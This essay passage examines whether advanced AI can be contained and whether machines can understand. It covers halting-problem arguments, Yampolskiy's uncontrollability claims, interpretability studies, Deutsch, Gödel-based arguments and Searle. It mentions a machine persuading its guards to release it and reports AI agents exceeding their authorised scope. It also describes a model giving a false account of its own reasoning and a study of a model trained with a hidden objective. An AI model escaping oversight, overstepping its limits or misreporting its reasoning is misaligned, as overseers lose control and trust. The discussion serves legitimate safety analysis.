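When Contrary is given its own text as input, it loops forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will loop forever. The checker is wrong either way, so no perfect checker exists.

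This does not mean that there is a particular program whose behavior can never be worked out. The five-state machines show that a method can exist that covers every machine up to a certain size. Alfonseca and colleagues explain that these methods must become more complicated without limit as the machines grow, so no single method covers all machines.

### Why no procedure can detect every harmful program

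The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues applies Turing's result to a procedure they call Harm. Given any program and its input, which might describe the whole state of the world, Harm would always correctly determine whether running the program will harm people.

1. Suppose that Harm exists.
2. Choose any program T and any input I.
3. Write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then carries out some action that is certain to harm people.
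4. While T is running, it only moves symbols around and hurts nobody. So the new program harms people if T stops, and only if T stops.
5. Apply Harm to the new program. If the answer is yes, T stops on I. If the answer is no, it never does.
6. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So Harm does not exist.

A program of this kind can be short and easy to understand. In 1742 the mathematician Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers, and nobody has proved it or found an exception. A program could test the even numbers one after another and open the floodgates of a dam if it found an exception. A student could write this program in an afternoon and explain every line, but nobody knows for certain whether it would ever open the floodgates.

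The proof is valid. To apply it to a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that such a machine could run any program on any input. They conclude that even in the best case, people will make errors when judging whether a machine is harmful, though perhaps at a very low rate.

But the errors don't have to be dangerous. The proof rules out a checker that always gives an answer and is always right, but we could still have one that approves a program only when it has a proof that the program is harmless and rejects everything else. Such a checker would reject the Goldbach program, along with many safe programs. People accept this inconvenience in other fields, as when an engineer closes a bridge because she can't certify it.

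### Building only what one can prove

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, replies that the proof is about arbitrary programs, which nobody has to build. The makers of the floodgate program, for example, can leave out the line about the floodgates. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is completely predictable, and engineers have proved that a whole operating system does what its design requires. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

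CSER also rejects the added assumption. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, but people choose what to work on for reasons rather than carrying out instructions at random. Engineers could likewise design a very capable machine that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They point out that formal verification, which proves that software meets its specification, works only for very restricted programs and inputs, such as those that schedule trains. A machine that helps with epidemics, poverty or climate change would have to take in the state of the world, so they think formal verification is useless for it. Alfonseca had already told Pearson (2016), a journalist at *Motherboard*, that he didn't think anyone could make sure a superintelligent AI would never harm people.

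This is a serious practical difficulty, but Turing's theorem doesn't show that it is insoluble. It arises partly because nobody has an exact definition of harm to people, or a complete model of how a printed sentence might lead to it. Engineers can prove that a program never writes to a certain part of a computer's memory, because they can define that condition exactly.

Fox objects to another part of the paper, its use of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Alfonseca and colleagues take the theorem to show that no procedure can decide for every program whether it is, for example, superintelligent. Fox points out that Rice's theorem covers only traits that depend on a program's outputs alone. It doesn't cover whether a program has exactly a hundred states, which one can settle by counting.

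Fox suspects that the traits people care about also depend on how a program works. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, he argues, people would not have thought it intelligent, however good the answers were. Similarly, a program could write a secret in its memory, erase it and then give a harmless answer. Its output would be the same as a safe program's, but anyone watching its memory could have read the secret.

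Fox is right that Rice's theorem doesn't settle such cases, but Turing's result can often be applied without it. Suppose people want to know whether a program is both fast and harmless on every input. Someone could write a program that runs T on I for as many steps as its own input has letters, then does harm only if T has stopped. Each run is short, but the program is harmless on every input only if T never stops. A procedure that could recognise all fast and harmless programs would therefore solve the halting problem. Fox suspects that containment is also undecidable, partly because a machine might persuade its guards to release it.

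A time limit does help with one run on one known input, because people can run a copy of the program in isolation for as many steps as the limit allows and see what it does. But the test takes as long as the run, which brings back Wiener's problem of speed, and the isolated copy needs a good enough imitation of the world to act on.

### Yampolskiy's wider claim

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further than Alfonseca and colleagues. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he draws on evidence from many fields besides the theory of computation to argue that people can never fully control advanced AI. He accepts that some machines are fully controllable, such as a simple noughts and crosses program, which people can check line by line and which is safe in every sense. But he concentrates on what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He argues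 that if people could control that, they could control anything easier.

This is true, but people who can't control the worst case may still be able to control the cases they choose to build. Yampolskiy answers that technological progress will eventually force everyone to face the worst case. That is a prediction about what people will do, so no theorem can establish it.

Yampolskiy also complains that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, although computer scientists normally make sure that a problem isn't impossible before they commit resources to it. This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes that a solution exists, but the lack of a proof is not evidence that control is impossible. Yampolskiy himself quotes a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single success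 would refute.

Whether people can fully control a machine depends largely on what "fully" means. Control in the ordinary sense doesn't require certainty: a driver controls her car without a proof that the brakes will never fail. Yampolskiy thinks there is no such thing as partial safety where human survival is at stake, but by that standard people don't fully control their nuclear weapons either. It is reasonable to demand more than ordinary control when a failure would be irreversible. The question is then how much risk people should accept.

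He also argues, more plausibly, that people would not want even a machine that followed every order exactly, because orders can be ambiguous or contradict one another. If its makers give it the wrong instruction, the machine will follow it and they may regret the result, as in the story of the monkey's paw.

### Programs that nobody wrote

The best answer to all these arguments is that makers decide what goes into their machines. Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that people would have almost no chance of controlling a superintelligent machine that arrived from outer space, but that they have a better chance with one they design themselves. Russell added that they lose this advantage if they use methods that guarantee they won't understand the result.

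Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and engineers don't write out a network's rules line by line. A neural network is a long calculation that contains an enormous number of adjustable weights. The engineers choose the general form of the calculation, the examples, and a measure E of how wrong the network's answers are. A training program then adjusts each weight w a little at a time:

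new w = w − η × (∂E/∂w)

Here ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error grows as w increases, and η is a small number that sets the size of the adjustment. For example, a network might have only one weight, w, which multiplies its input. The engineers want the answer 6 for the input 2, and w starts at 1, so the first answer is 2. If E is the square of the difference between the network's answer and 6, it equals 16, and it falls at a rate of 16 as w increases. With η at 0.05, the new weight is 1.8 and the next answer is 3.6. Repeating the adjustment brings the weight as close to 3 as the engineers want, though they never entered that value themselves.

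It's easy to see what a program with one weight has learned. Large networks have billions of weights, and hardly any of them means anything by itself. Samuel's draughts program, an early and much simpler case, also adjusted its own weights, but Samuel had chosen the features they multiplied, so he could read a high weight on mobility as a preference for mobile pieces. In a modern network, training determines the features too.

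Training also leaves open what the network will do with cases unlike its examples. Suppose engineers train a network to recognise sheep, using photographs in which every sheep stands on grass. The network may learn to recognise sheep, grass, or some mixture of the two, and it will score equally well on those photographs in each case. The engineers have specified the answers they wanted for certain inputs but not the rule that produces them. Wiener had already noticed that such methods leave the designer without an effective understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions.

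Interpretability researchers try to recover that understanding by studying what happens inside a trained network. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced some of the steps by which one of the company's Claude models produced its answers. When they asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found internal activity that stood for Texas. When they replaced this with the activity that stood for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. The answer changed as they had predicted, which is good evidence that they had found a real step in the calculation. They also found that when the model wrote rhyming verse, it selected the rhyming word for the end of a line before it began the line.

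Their study of arithmetic was less reassuring. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the answer along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, carrying the 1. So a model can give a wrong account of how it reached a correct answer.

The same researchers reported that these methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even on short prompts, the methods captured only part of the calculation, and a person needed hours to understand the result. In the same year, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that one popular technique for finding concepts inside networks did worse than much simpler methods at detecting harmful requests.

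Interpretability can still help find faults. In another experiment in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three of them did, with help from the model's internal activity or its training data. The fourth team had access to neither and failed. But the teams knew there was something to find. A proof of safety would require showing that a network contains no dangerous tendency at all, which is much harder.

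Makers keep part of their old advantage. They still write the software around the network, including the part that controls which files the network can open and which other computers it can reach. They can test that software, and sometimes prove things about it, without understanding the network.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that some of its AI agents had exceeded their authorised scope and affected other organisations. OpenAI did not identify its agents as the likely cause until about a week after they had acted.

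## People as universal explainers

Engineers train a neural network to give answers that they have specified in advance. Deutsch thinks that nobody can produce the most important human ability in this way. That ability is creating explanations, and it is his candidate for what people do with physical laws that existing machines can't do. His argument goes like this:

1. Knowledge grows when someone guesses at the solution to a problem and then criticises the guess.
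2. A good explanation applies to far more than the cases that prompted it.
3. With the right knowledge, people could do anything that the laws of physics don't forbid.
4. People can create an explanation of anything that has one.
5. So people can bring about any change in the world that the laws of physics allow.

### Guesses that go beyond the evidence

Deutsch, following Popper, holds that people start with a problem, usually a conflict between two ideas, then guess at a solution and look for what is wrong with the guess. Many people think instead that scientists collect observations and then derive a theory from them. In *The Deutsch Files II* (2024), a conversation with the investor Naval, Deutsch discussed Mercury, whose orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. Some astronomers guessed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, worked out where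 that planet would have to be, and didn't find it. Einstein guessed that gravity is a curvature of space and time, and his theory gave the right figure. By then astronomers had known about the discrepancy for more than fifty years, and measuring Mercury's orbit more often would not have given them the idea of curved space-time.

Deutsch thinks that even imitation requires guesses. A child who watches a man make fire sees him cut a groove in some wood and gather dry kindling, but she may also see him scratch his nose. To copy the right actions, she has to guess what each one is for. Deutsch argues that Bayesian updating can't produce such a guess, because it only uses evidence to raise or lower the probability of hypotheses that someone has already thought of.

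Deutsch judges explanations partly by how hard it is to change their details. *Book Review*, an online review of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, illustrates this with the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold. Nothing in the theory explains how grass could do this, so its inventor could just as well have chosen two kilograms. Newton's theory of gravity is much harder to alter, because the same law has to account for a falling apple, the Moon's orbit and the tides. It also works for things Newton never saw, such as a spacecraft on its way to Saturn. Deutsch calls this the reach of an explanation. Newton didn't know the value of the constant in his law, which Henry Cavendish's experiment later supplied, but Deutsch told Naval that learning the value didn't change the explanation.

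### What knowledge can do

The American writer Sam Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, questioned Deutsch about step 3, which Deutsch calls the "momentous dichotomy". Either the laws of nature forbid a change in the world, or someone with the right knowledge could bring it about. The proof is that if nobody could ever make some change, whatever they knew, that would be a regularity in nature, and there would have to be a law that explained it. That law would forbid the change.

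Harris worried that this was a trick of words. He imagined two surgeons on an island with a friend who has appendicitis. They know how to remove an appendix, but everything on the island is as soft as cheese, so they can't make a scalpel. No law of nature forbids appendectomies, yet they can't perform one. Deutsch agreed that perhaps no knowledge on the island could save the friend, but replied that the laws of physics impose this limit too, since they determine what anyone can make out of those materials. This reply preserves the dichotomy but weakens it, because it now covers only what the laws allow people to do from where they are, with what they have, in the time available.

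Deutsch thinks materials matter much less in the long run, because atoms are the same everywhere. He describes a cube of space between the galaxies, as large as the solar system and almost empty apart from stray hydrogen atoms. It will stay that way if nobody does anything, but people could send it a machine that builds whatever its program describes, like a very advanced 3D printer. The machine would collect the hydrogen, turn it into heavier elements and build a space station, where people could live and create the knowledge to go further. The cube already contained the hydrogen, so it lacked only knowledge in a physical form.

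Deutsch's best example is the Sun. Astrophysicists expect it to swell into a red giant in about five billion years, based on its mass, its composition and the laws of nuclear physics. He points out that the forecast assumes nobody will interfere. Our descendants may learn how to remove some of the Sun's matter, which would make it burn its fuel more slowly. The Sun's colour in the distant future would then depend on what people learn and what they decide to do. Nobody can predict that from astrophysics, or predict a discovery in detail without making it. Deutsch gave Harris a smaller example. Astronomers who detected an alien civilisation would open champagne, so whether a cork leaves a bottle on Earth may depend on whether there is life on a distant planet.

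These examples show that knowledge can have physical effects on any scale. But something can transform a planet without explaining anything, as bacteria did when they filled the Earth's atmosphere with oxygen. The dichotomy also establishes only that some possible knowledge would be enough, not that people can find it, so the argument now depends on step 4.

### Why he thinks the ability is all or nothing

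Harris questioned step 4. Evolution fitted human minds for a particular way of life, so there may be truths that people can't grasp, just as a chicken can't grasp quantum computing. Dwarkesh Patel raised the same doubt in *David Deutsch*, and Deutsch answered it in two parts.

The first part is about hardware. The brain is a universal computer, so another being's computer could surpass it only in speed or memory. Deutsch argues that even if love or mathematical insight required a special part of the brain, an artificial device could replace it. Such a part could affect the rest of the brain only through electrical and chemical signals, which the device could compute and send instead.

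The second part is about ideas. Deutsch says that anyone who thinks some truth is beyond human understanding needs to explain why. Mathematicians can say that some questions are undecidable because they have proved it, not out of modesty. Even if a law of physics contained an uncomputable function, physicists could still call it f(x) and study its properties.

It's fair to ask for an explanation, but the lack of one doesn't show that there is no limit. Deutsch accepts that his view is philosophical and that no experiment could refute it.

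Deutsch also denies that animals have even a little of the ability. Patel described a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps onto a door handle, without having seen anyone open a door that way. It seems to have guessed how the handle works and tested the guess. Deutsch replied that genes can contain very sophisticated programs for dealing with new situations. A wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest has never seen that pattern of trees before, but Deutsch doesn't call the chase creative, because the same program would lead another wolf to do the same thing in the same circumstances. He adds that animals can't tell a story about the chases they carry out.

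The point about stories is good, but the point about the next wolf doesn't work. Deutsch himself says we can assume an AGI is a deterministic program, and a deterministic program also does the same thing in the same circumstances. He may mean that wolves with the same genes behave alike, while people with the same genes have different ideas. But we would have to study wolves to find out whether that's true, and the difference could easily turn out to be one of degree.

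He has a better argument from biology. In his essay for the Oxford Martin School, he reasons that because humans have the ability and apes don't, the instructions for it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. That fits the idea of a single missing component, since one missing part can remove an ability entirely, as a car without a clutch can't move at all. But it also fits an ability that grows gradually and has dramatic effects once it passes a certain level.

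If Deutsch is right, people differ from chimpanzees in kind. He thinks a chimpanzee's brain may already have nearly enough memory and speed but lacks the right program. He guesses that surgeons who could rearrange individual neurons could install one, though he thinks it would be immoral to try. Harris described this view as a kind of "cognitive escape velocity", but the comparison is misleading, because reaching escape velocity only takes more speed.

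### Explainers and everything else

Deutsch draws the difference in kind between beings that can create explanations and everything else, rather than between humans and machines. The explainers include humans and would include any AGI or alien that could do the same, but not animals or present-day computer programs. He also counts some of our ancestors who lived before modern humans appeared, because they made clothes and campfires with knowledge that was not in their genes.

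Deutsch thinks an AGI is possible, so his view doesn't support the claim that humans will always differ in kind from machines. In his view, an AGI would be a person, because being a person depends on the ability to create explanations, not on what one is made of. It would differ from humans only in speed, memory and knowledge.

### His case against present AI

Deutsch's main objection to existing AI is that people choose its goals for it. His standard example is chess. A chess program has to find moves that lead to checkmate, but there are too many possible continuations to examine them all. Deutsch claims that every improvement since Turing designed a chess program in 1948 has come from concentrating the search on the branches most likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could decide instead to play for the most interesting position, or give up and invent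 another game.

Deutsch noticed the same limitation during a lecture about walking robots, probably in the 1980s. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varied the robots' movements and kept the variants that walked best. The robots came to walk in ways their makers hadn't foreseen, and the makers called this creativity. He told Naval he realised that if he came back in a year or two, the robots would be doing nothing new unless a graduate student had thought of it. Biological evolution keeps producing new kinds of organism, and he says nobody has managed to write a simulation that does the same.

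*Creative blocks*, the full version of David Deutsch's Oxford Martin School essay, makes a further argument. Programmers normally start by specifying which outputs are acceptable. Suppose someone asks them for a program that explains dark matter, the unseen matter astronomers infer from the motions of galaxies, and gives them a list of acceptable explanations. If the program produces one of these, it hasn't created a new explanation, because whoever wrote the list already had it.

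People can often specify a test without knowing the answer. Someone who doesn't know the factors of a number can still check a proposed pair by multiplying them. Similarly, a program could propose theories of dark matter and compare their predictions with the motions of galaxies. Deutsch would say that predictions are only a tiny part of a theory's content, so a theory could pass every test and still be a bad explanation. Human scientists face this difficulty too, and they manage with imperfect tests and a good deal of argument.

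In Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the psychologist Steven Pinker objected that a machine's goals are separate from its intelligence. People could give it a problem, such as curing a disease, and leave it free to think of any solution. Deutsch replied that in 1900 nobody would have guessed that the properties of the uranium atom would help supply the electricity people wanted in 2000. A machine built never to think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power.

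The example shows that nobody should decide in advance which ideas a problem-solver may consider. Pinker had already granted this and was asking why the goal couldn't stay the same. Deutsch answered that a machine looking for new sources of electricity would need values to choose between steam, electrochemistry and sunlight, and that if it couldn't revise those values it would eventually stop making progress. This is plausible for intermediate goals, but an engineer can abandon steam for solar power, and solar power for uranium, and still want cheap electricity.

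Training a system against a fixed standard of success doesn't prove that the system can only ever pursue that standard, because a goal can govern the process that makes a mind without governing the mind itself. Natural selection, for example, favours genes that get copied, yet it produced people who choose to be celibate. Deutsch told Harris that people can even turn an inborn fear of heights into the pleasure of parachuting. Deutsch could reply that evolution is open-ended and training isn't. That would be a reason to doubt that training will produce an explainer, but it wouldn't show that this is impossible.

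Pinker thought a poem by ChatGPT on Deutsch's website was pretty creative. Deutsch disagreed, pointing out that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before. He's right that novelty isn't enough to make something creative. But the fact that people choose a program's task doesn't settle whether the program is creative. A student can come up with a new explanation even when a teacher sets the problem, and so could a program.

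### Finite brains

Strictly speaking, a universal computer needs unlimited memory and time, and people have neither. Deutsch replies that people have been extending their memories since they invented writing, and he likes a remark attributed to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." He told Harris that if an alien's explanation took up a terabyte and a human brain could hold only a hundred gigabytes, an implant could provide the rest without breaking any law of physics.

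Time is harder to add than memory. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch pointed out that universality would mean very little in a computer that could carry out only one step in the lifetime of the universe. In his example, a computer that takes a microsecond to multiply one digit by another can multiply 4,220,851 by 2,594,209 in 49 microseconds, because each of the seven digits in one number has to be multiplied by each of the seven in the other. Factorising the answer, 10,949,769,651,859, takes the same computer just over a second if it tries 2 and then every odd number in turn. Each extra digit in the number to be factorised roughly triples the time, and Deutsch estimated that when the factors have 25 digits each, factorising would occupy all the computers on Earth for centuries.

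A task can be possible in principle for a universal machine but take too long to be practical, and the same could be true of finding an explanation. If the best human minds needed a million years to find one, their ability to find it eventually would not be much use. Deutsch infers from the history of science that people have found each new theory in a reasonable time by starting from the one before. This has been true so far, but nothing guarantees that the next theory will be as close to the current one.

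Even if people can carry out any computation with pencil and paper, it doesn't follow that they can understand whatever a computer could work out. With enough paper and patience, a clerk could correctly carry out every step of the five-state busy beaver and understand nothing about it, never noticing that its blocks of ones grow according to a rule.

Deutsch doesn't say that it does, since he thinks understanding requires an explanation. Paper can help with that too. Mathematicians write down long proofs they couldn't keep in their heads, and they still understand the main idea. The difficult case would be an explanation whose main idea was too big for a human mind. Deutsch would add memory to the mind until the idea fitted. That might work, but his claim would then be about what people could become. The person who understood the explanation might also be unable to convey it to anyone without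 the added memory.

### Ants and washing machines

Universal computation is not enough to make something a universal explainer. Deutsch told Pinker that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer. Mathematicians have found universality in systems with only a few simple rules, so an ant's nervous system might also be universal if it had enough memory, but nobody expects ants to discover quantum theory.

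Deutsch's answer about Harris's chicken would apply to the ant. He says the chicken certainly has too little memory and is also running the wrong program, one that lacks the knowledge of how to learn a language or what an explanation is. He doubts that its neurons are too slow.

That is a good answer, but it undermines one of Deutsch's own arguments. If the program makes the difference, then the universality of the brain's hardware shows only that a program able to explain everything could run on a brain with enough memory, not that the human program is one. People can't load a new program into their heads whenever they need one, so they have to learn with the minds they already have, and those minds may have built-in habits that learning can't change.

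The best evidence for Deutsch's view is the history of science. Nothing in the lives of early humans prepared them for quantum theory or curved space-time, but people understand both. This makes a limit just beyond what people already know unlikely, but it can't show that there is no limit, since people might not even notice truths they can't grasp.

### The same ability, unequal people

People also differ greatly in what they learn and discover. Patel mentioned a survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of American adults were at the lowest level of literacy, and said that people at this level can't do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing.

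Deutsch said they could learn to understand it. He allows for exceptions, such as severe brain damage, but thinks a problem affecting so many people must lie in their software, meaning their knowledge, interests and habits of thought. He compared them with his friend Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but doesn't want it enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to move abroad and quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. He thinks people who can't read a driving licence would have to learn a whole culture as well as a skill.

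Patel replied that the IQ scores of identical twins adopted by different families still correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggested that the cause might be some unknown shared trait that affects how parents treat the twins, perhaps between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. This is possible, but by his own standards it's a bad explanation, because nobody has identified the trait and he could have chosen almost any other age.

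The twin studies don't refute Deutsch's claim about universality, however. As Pinker explained in the conversation with Walker, heritability measures how much genes account for differences within a group, not what any one person is able to learn. The studies do make it hard to believe that differences in achievement come only from choice and culture. Deutsch accepts that some of a person's software can be genetic, so calling a difference "software" doesn't mean it's easy to change. Someone who needed two hundred years of study to master quantum theory would be universal in principle but would die before mastering it.

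Harris asked Deutsch to imagine a world in which nobody could understand Turing's work. Deutsch replied that something like this had really happened, because for hundreds of thousands of years people had the ability to do science but made almost no progress, since their cultures suppressed new ideas. Others put more weight on small populations, which Deutsch thinks were never the biggest factor. If either explanation is right, people can be universal explainers for thousands of generations without living much differently.

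He also does not think that explainers are equal today. In the essay for the Oxford Martin School, he says that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people. The gap between a human and an AGI could therefore be at least as large, even if each could in principle understand everything the other does.

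## Arguments that no computer can understand

Deutsch thinks a computer could understand everything people can if somebody found the right program. Other writers have argued that no such program exists. If they are correct, people differ from computers in kind and always will. Their best-known arguments start from a theorem of logic, a thought experiment about Chinese, and the complexity of the brain.

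### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, stated so exactly that a computer could check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system that covers the addition and multiplication of whole numbers can prove every true statement about those numbers.

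Gödel's method was to turn formulas into numbers, so that statements about numbers could also be about the system. Suppose that the symbol 0 has the code 1 and the equals sign has the code 2. The formula 0 = 0 then has the codes 1, 2, 1, and one can pack these into a single number by using them as powers of the first three primes:

2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90

Factorising 90 gives the formula back. A proof is a series of formulas, so it has a number too, and whether it proves a given formula becomes a question of arithmetic. Gödel used this to construct a statement, G, which in effect means "this system cannot prove G".

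G means that the system cannot prove G. If the system did prove G, it could check the number that encodes that proof and so prove that G has a proof. This contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, which means that G is true. Gödel's second theorem is that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

### Lucas's argument

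The British philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, thought that this showed minds to be different from machines:

1. A computer follows definite rules, so what it can prove corresponds to the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and covers arithmetic, the computer can't prove the system's Gödel statement.
3. A mathematician can see that the statement is true.
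4. So she can do something that the computer can't.
5. The same is true of any other computer, so no computer can do everything a mind can.

One reply is to give the computer the missing statement as an extra axiom. Lucas answered that this creates a different machine with its own Gödel statement. A programmer could make the machine keep adding such statements for ever, but the endless list would still come from a finite rule. A mathematician could use that rule to find a statement that the list leaves out.

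Turing had remarked in 1950 that a person who wins in this way beats only one machine, not all of them at once. Lucas replied that one failure per machine was enough, because he was trying to show only that minds are different from machines, not that they are better. He admitted that the question the machine fails on is "niggling".

### Who knows that the system is consistent?

The trouble is in step 3. Gödel proved that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true. The usual systems of arithmetic can prove this conditional, so a computer can prove it too. To assert G outright, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* reports a wide consensus that arguments like Lucas's fail here, because it is highly implausible that people can always tell whether a system is consistent. For example, Gottlob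 Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, based arithmetic on principles about sets that seemed obvious to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction.

Lucas knew about this problem. He argued that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them, and that an inconsistent system could prove anything, whereas people don't believe just anything. He also thought that people must assume they are consistent in order to think at all. Perhaps they must, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out, the assumption could still be wrong.

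The relevant system is also much bigger than ordinary arithmetic, because it would have to contain everything a mathematician could ever prove. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested in 1967 that such a system might be too complicated for anyone to construct its Gödel statement. People could then be machines without being able to tell which machines they are. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him construct the statement. They might, but he would still have to know that such a large system contained no contradiction.

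People seem to have blind spots of the same sort. In 1962 C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everyone else can see that it is true, provided Lucas is consistent, but nobody would infer from this that their minds differ in kind from his.

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself concluded more cautiously that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number equations that people can never solve. He believed that the mind surpasses machines but recognised that his theorems didn't prove it. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, agrees that the theorems alone do not refute the view that the mind is a machine.

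Mind Matters' *Why I Doubt That AI Can Match the Human Mind* gives a popular version of the argument, claiming that computers only derive theorems while people supply the axioms, and that this is a difference "of kind, not of quantity". But Lucas had already discussed a machine that supplies its own axioms. The logician Hartley Rogers proposed that such a machine could adopt unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and drop any that led to a contradiction. Lucas objected that the machine's rules for choosing axioms would give it a new Gödel statement, which again raises the question of how anyone knows that the enlarged system is consistent. A computer can easily produce axioms, but choosing the right ones is hard, as Frege found when his own turned out to be inconsistent.

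If Lucas were right, computers would have a real but very small limit. He thought machines might outdo people in nearly all other respects. He also allowed that engineers might build something so complex that it had a mind of its own and could answer Gödel's question correctly. He would have refused to call it a machine, but that would not make it easier to control.

### Penrose's argument

The mathematician Roger Penrose defended a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and added a new one in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found the new one much more interesting. In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) restated it roughly like this:

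1. Suppose that a formal system F contains every method of proof that a mathematician could ever use, so that in this sense she is F.
2. She trusts her methods, so she concludes that if she is F, then F proves only truths.
3. She adds the assumption "I am F" to the system and calls the result F′. If she is F, then F′ proves only truths as well, so its Gödel statement is true and F′ cannot prove it.
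4. But she has just worked out that this statement is true, using her own methods and the assumption that she is F. F′ contains both, so it should be able to prove the statement.
5. This is a contradiction, so she is not F.

Chalmers objected that any reasoner, computer or not, can be led into contradiction if it claims to know that its own reasoning is sound. The contradiction may therefore come from step 2 rather than from the supposition that the mathematician is F. Penrose replied that the problem disappears if the mathematician claims only that particular computations will never stop.

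Even if this restriction avoids the paradox, mathematicians can be wrong about computations too. Penrose accepts that they make mistakes, but says these can be corrected and that his argument is about what mathematicians can perceive in principle. He also concedes that the whole mathematical community may fall well short of this ideal. In that case, real mathematicians could be computers that approximate an ideal they can't reach. He asks how a mere computer could strive for something that no computer can achieve. Programs already do something like it when they prove that many programs will never stop, although no program can settle every case.

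Penrose also argues that natural selection is very unlikely to have given our remote ancestors an algorithm powerful enough for advanced mathematics, because they had no use for such mathematics. He thinks natural selection favoured a general ability to understand, which he believes isn't computational. But it could just as well have favoured a general learning algorithm, which people later applied to mathematics.

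### Why he needs new physics

Penrose believes that minds depend on brains and that brains are physical. On this view, if a mathematician does something no computer can do, some physical process in her brain must be beyond computation. The known laws of physics don't seem to allow for such a process. As far as anyone can tell, a computer can approximate what these laws predict to any desired accuracy, and the randomness in quantum theory wouldn't help anybody see that a theorem is true.

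So Penrose looks for a new law in a part of quantum theory that physicists still argue about. A particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once, which changes smoothly according to Schrödinger's equation. Yet whenever someone measures the particle, they find it in only one of those states. Penrose thinks that gravity is the reason. An object in two places at once would bend space-time in two ways at once, and he proposes that this is unstable and lasts for a time of roughly

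τ ≈ ħ/E

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E is a gravitational energy that measures how much the two arrangements of mass differ. Heavy objects therefore settle into one place almost immediately, while an electron can remain in a superposition for a very long time.

He then suggests that nature's choice between the states follows a law that no computer could calculate, rather than being random. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells, where a single choice could alter the connections between thousands of cells. Penrose admitted that his reasons for expecting the law to be non-computable were "far from conclusive". He also agreed with a critic, Stanley Klein, that it was hard to see how a superposition could survive in microtubules or spread from one nerve cell to the next.

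Most physicists and neuroscientists remain sceptical. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions in microtubules would last about a ten-trillionth of a second, while nerve cells take about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and others dispute his figures. In 2020 physicists working under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy reported finding no sign of the faint radiation that the simplest theory of gravitational collapse predicts. Other versions of the theory remain possible.

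There is some evidence that microtubules matter to consciousness. In 2024 researchers at Wellesley College reported that rats took longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic if they had first received a drug that stabilises microtubules. But this is far from showing that anything in a brain is beyond computation. Even if the brain were a quantum computer, it could compute only what an ordinary computer can, though perhaps much faster.

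If Penrose were right about all of this, the computers people now build could never understand mathematics as people do, but engineers might still build a device that used the new physics. Penrose also extends his conclusion from mathematics to understanding in general, which requires a further argument because most of what people do every day doesn't involve Gödel statements.

### The Chinese room

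In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle published an argument that doesn't depend on mathematics. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He finds the matching shapes in the book, follows the rules and passes out other symbols. The rules are so good that the people outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's. Yet he doesn't understand a word, and he may not even realise that the symbols are questions.

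Searle's argument was:

1. A computer running a program handles symbols only according to their shape.
2. Someone can handle symbols according to their shape without knowing what they mean, as the man in the room does.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the program is.

Searle attacked what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program would literally have a mind. He accepted that machines can think, because he considered the brain a machine. He even allowed that people might build an artificial thinker if they could reproduce whatever in the brain causes understanding. But he thought a computer simulation of a brain wouldn't understand Chinese, just as a simulated rainstorm wouldn't get anyone wet.

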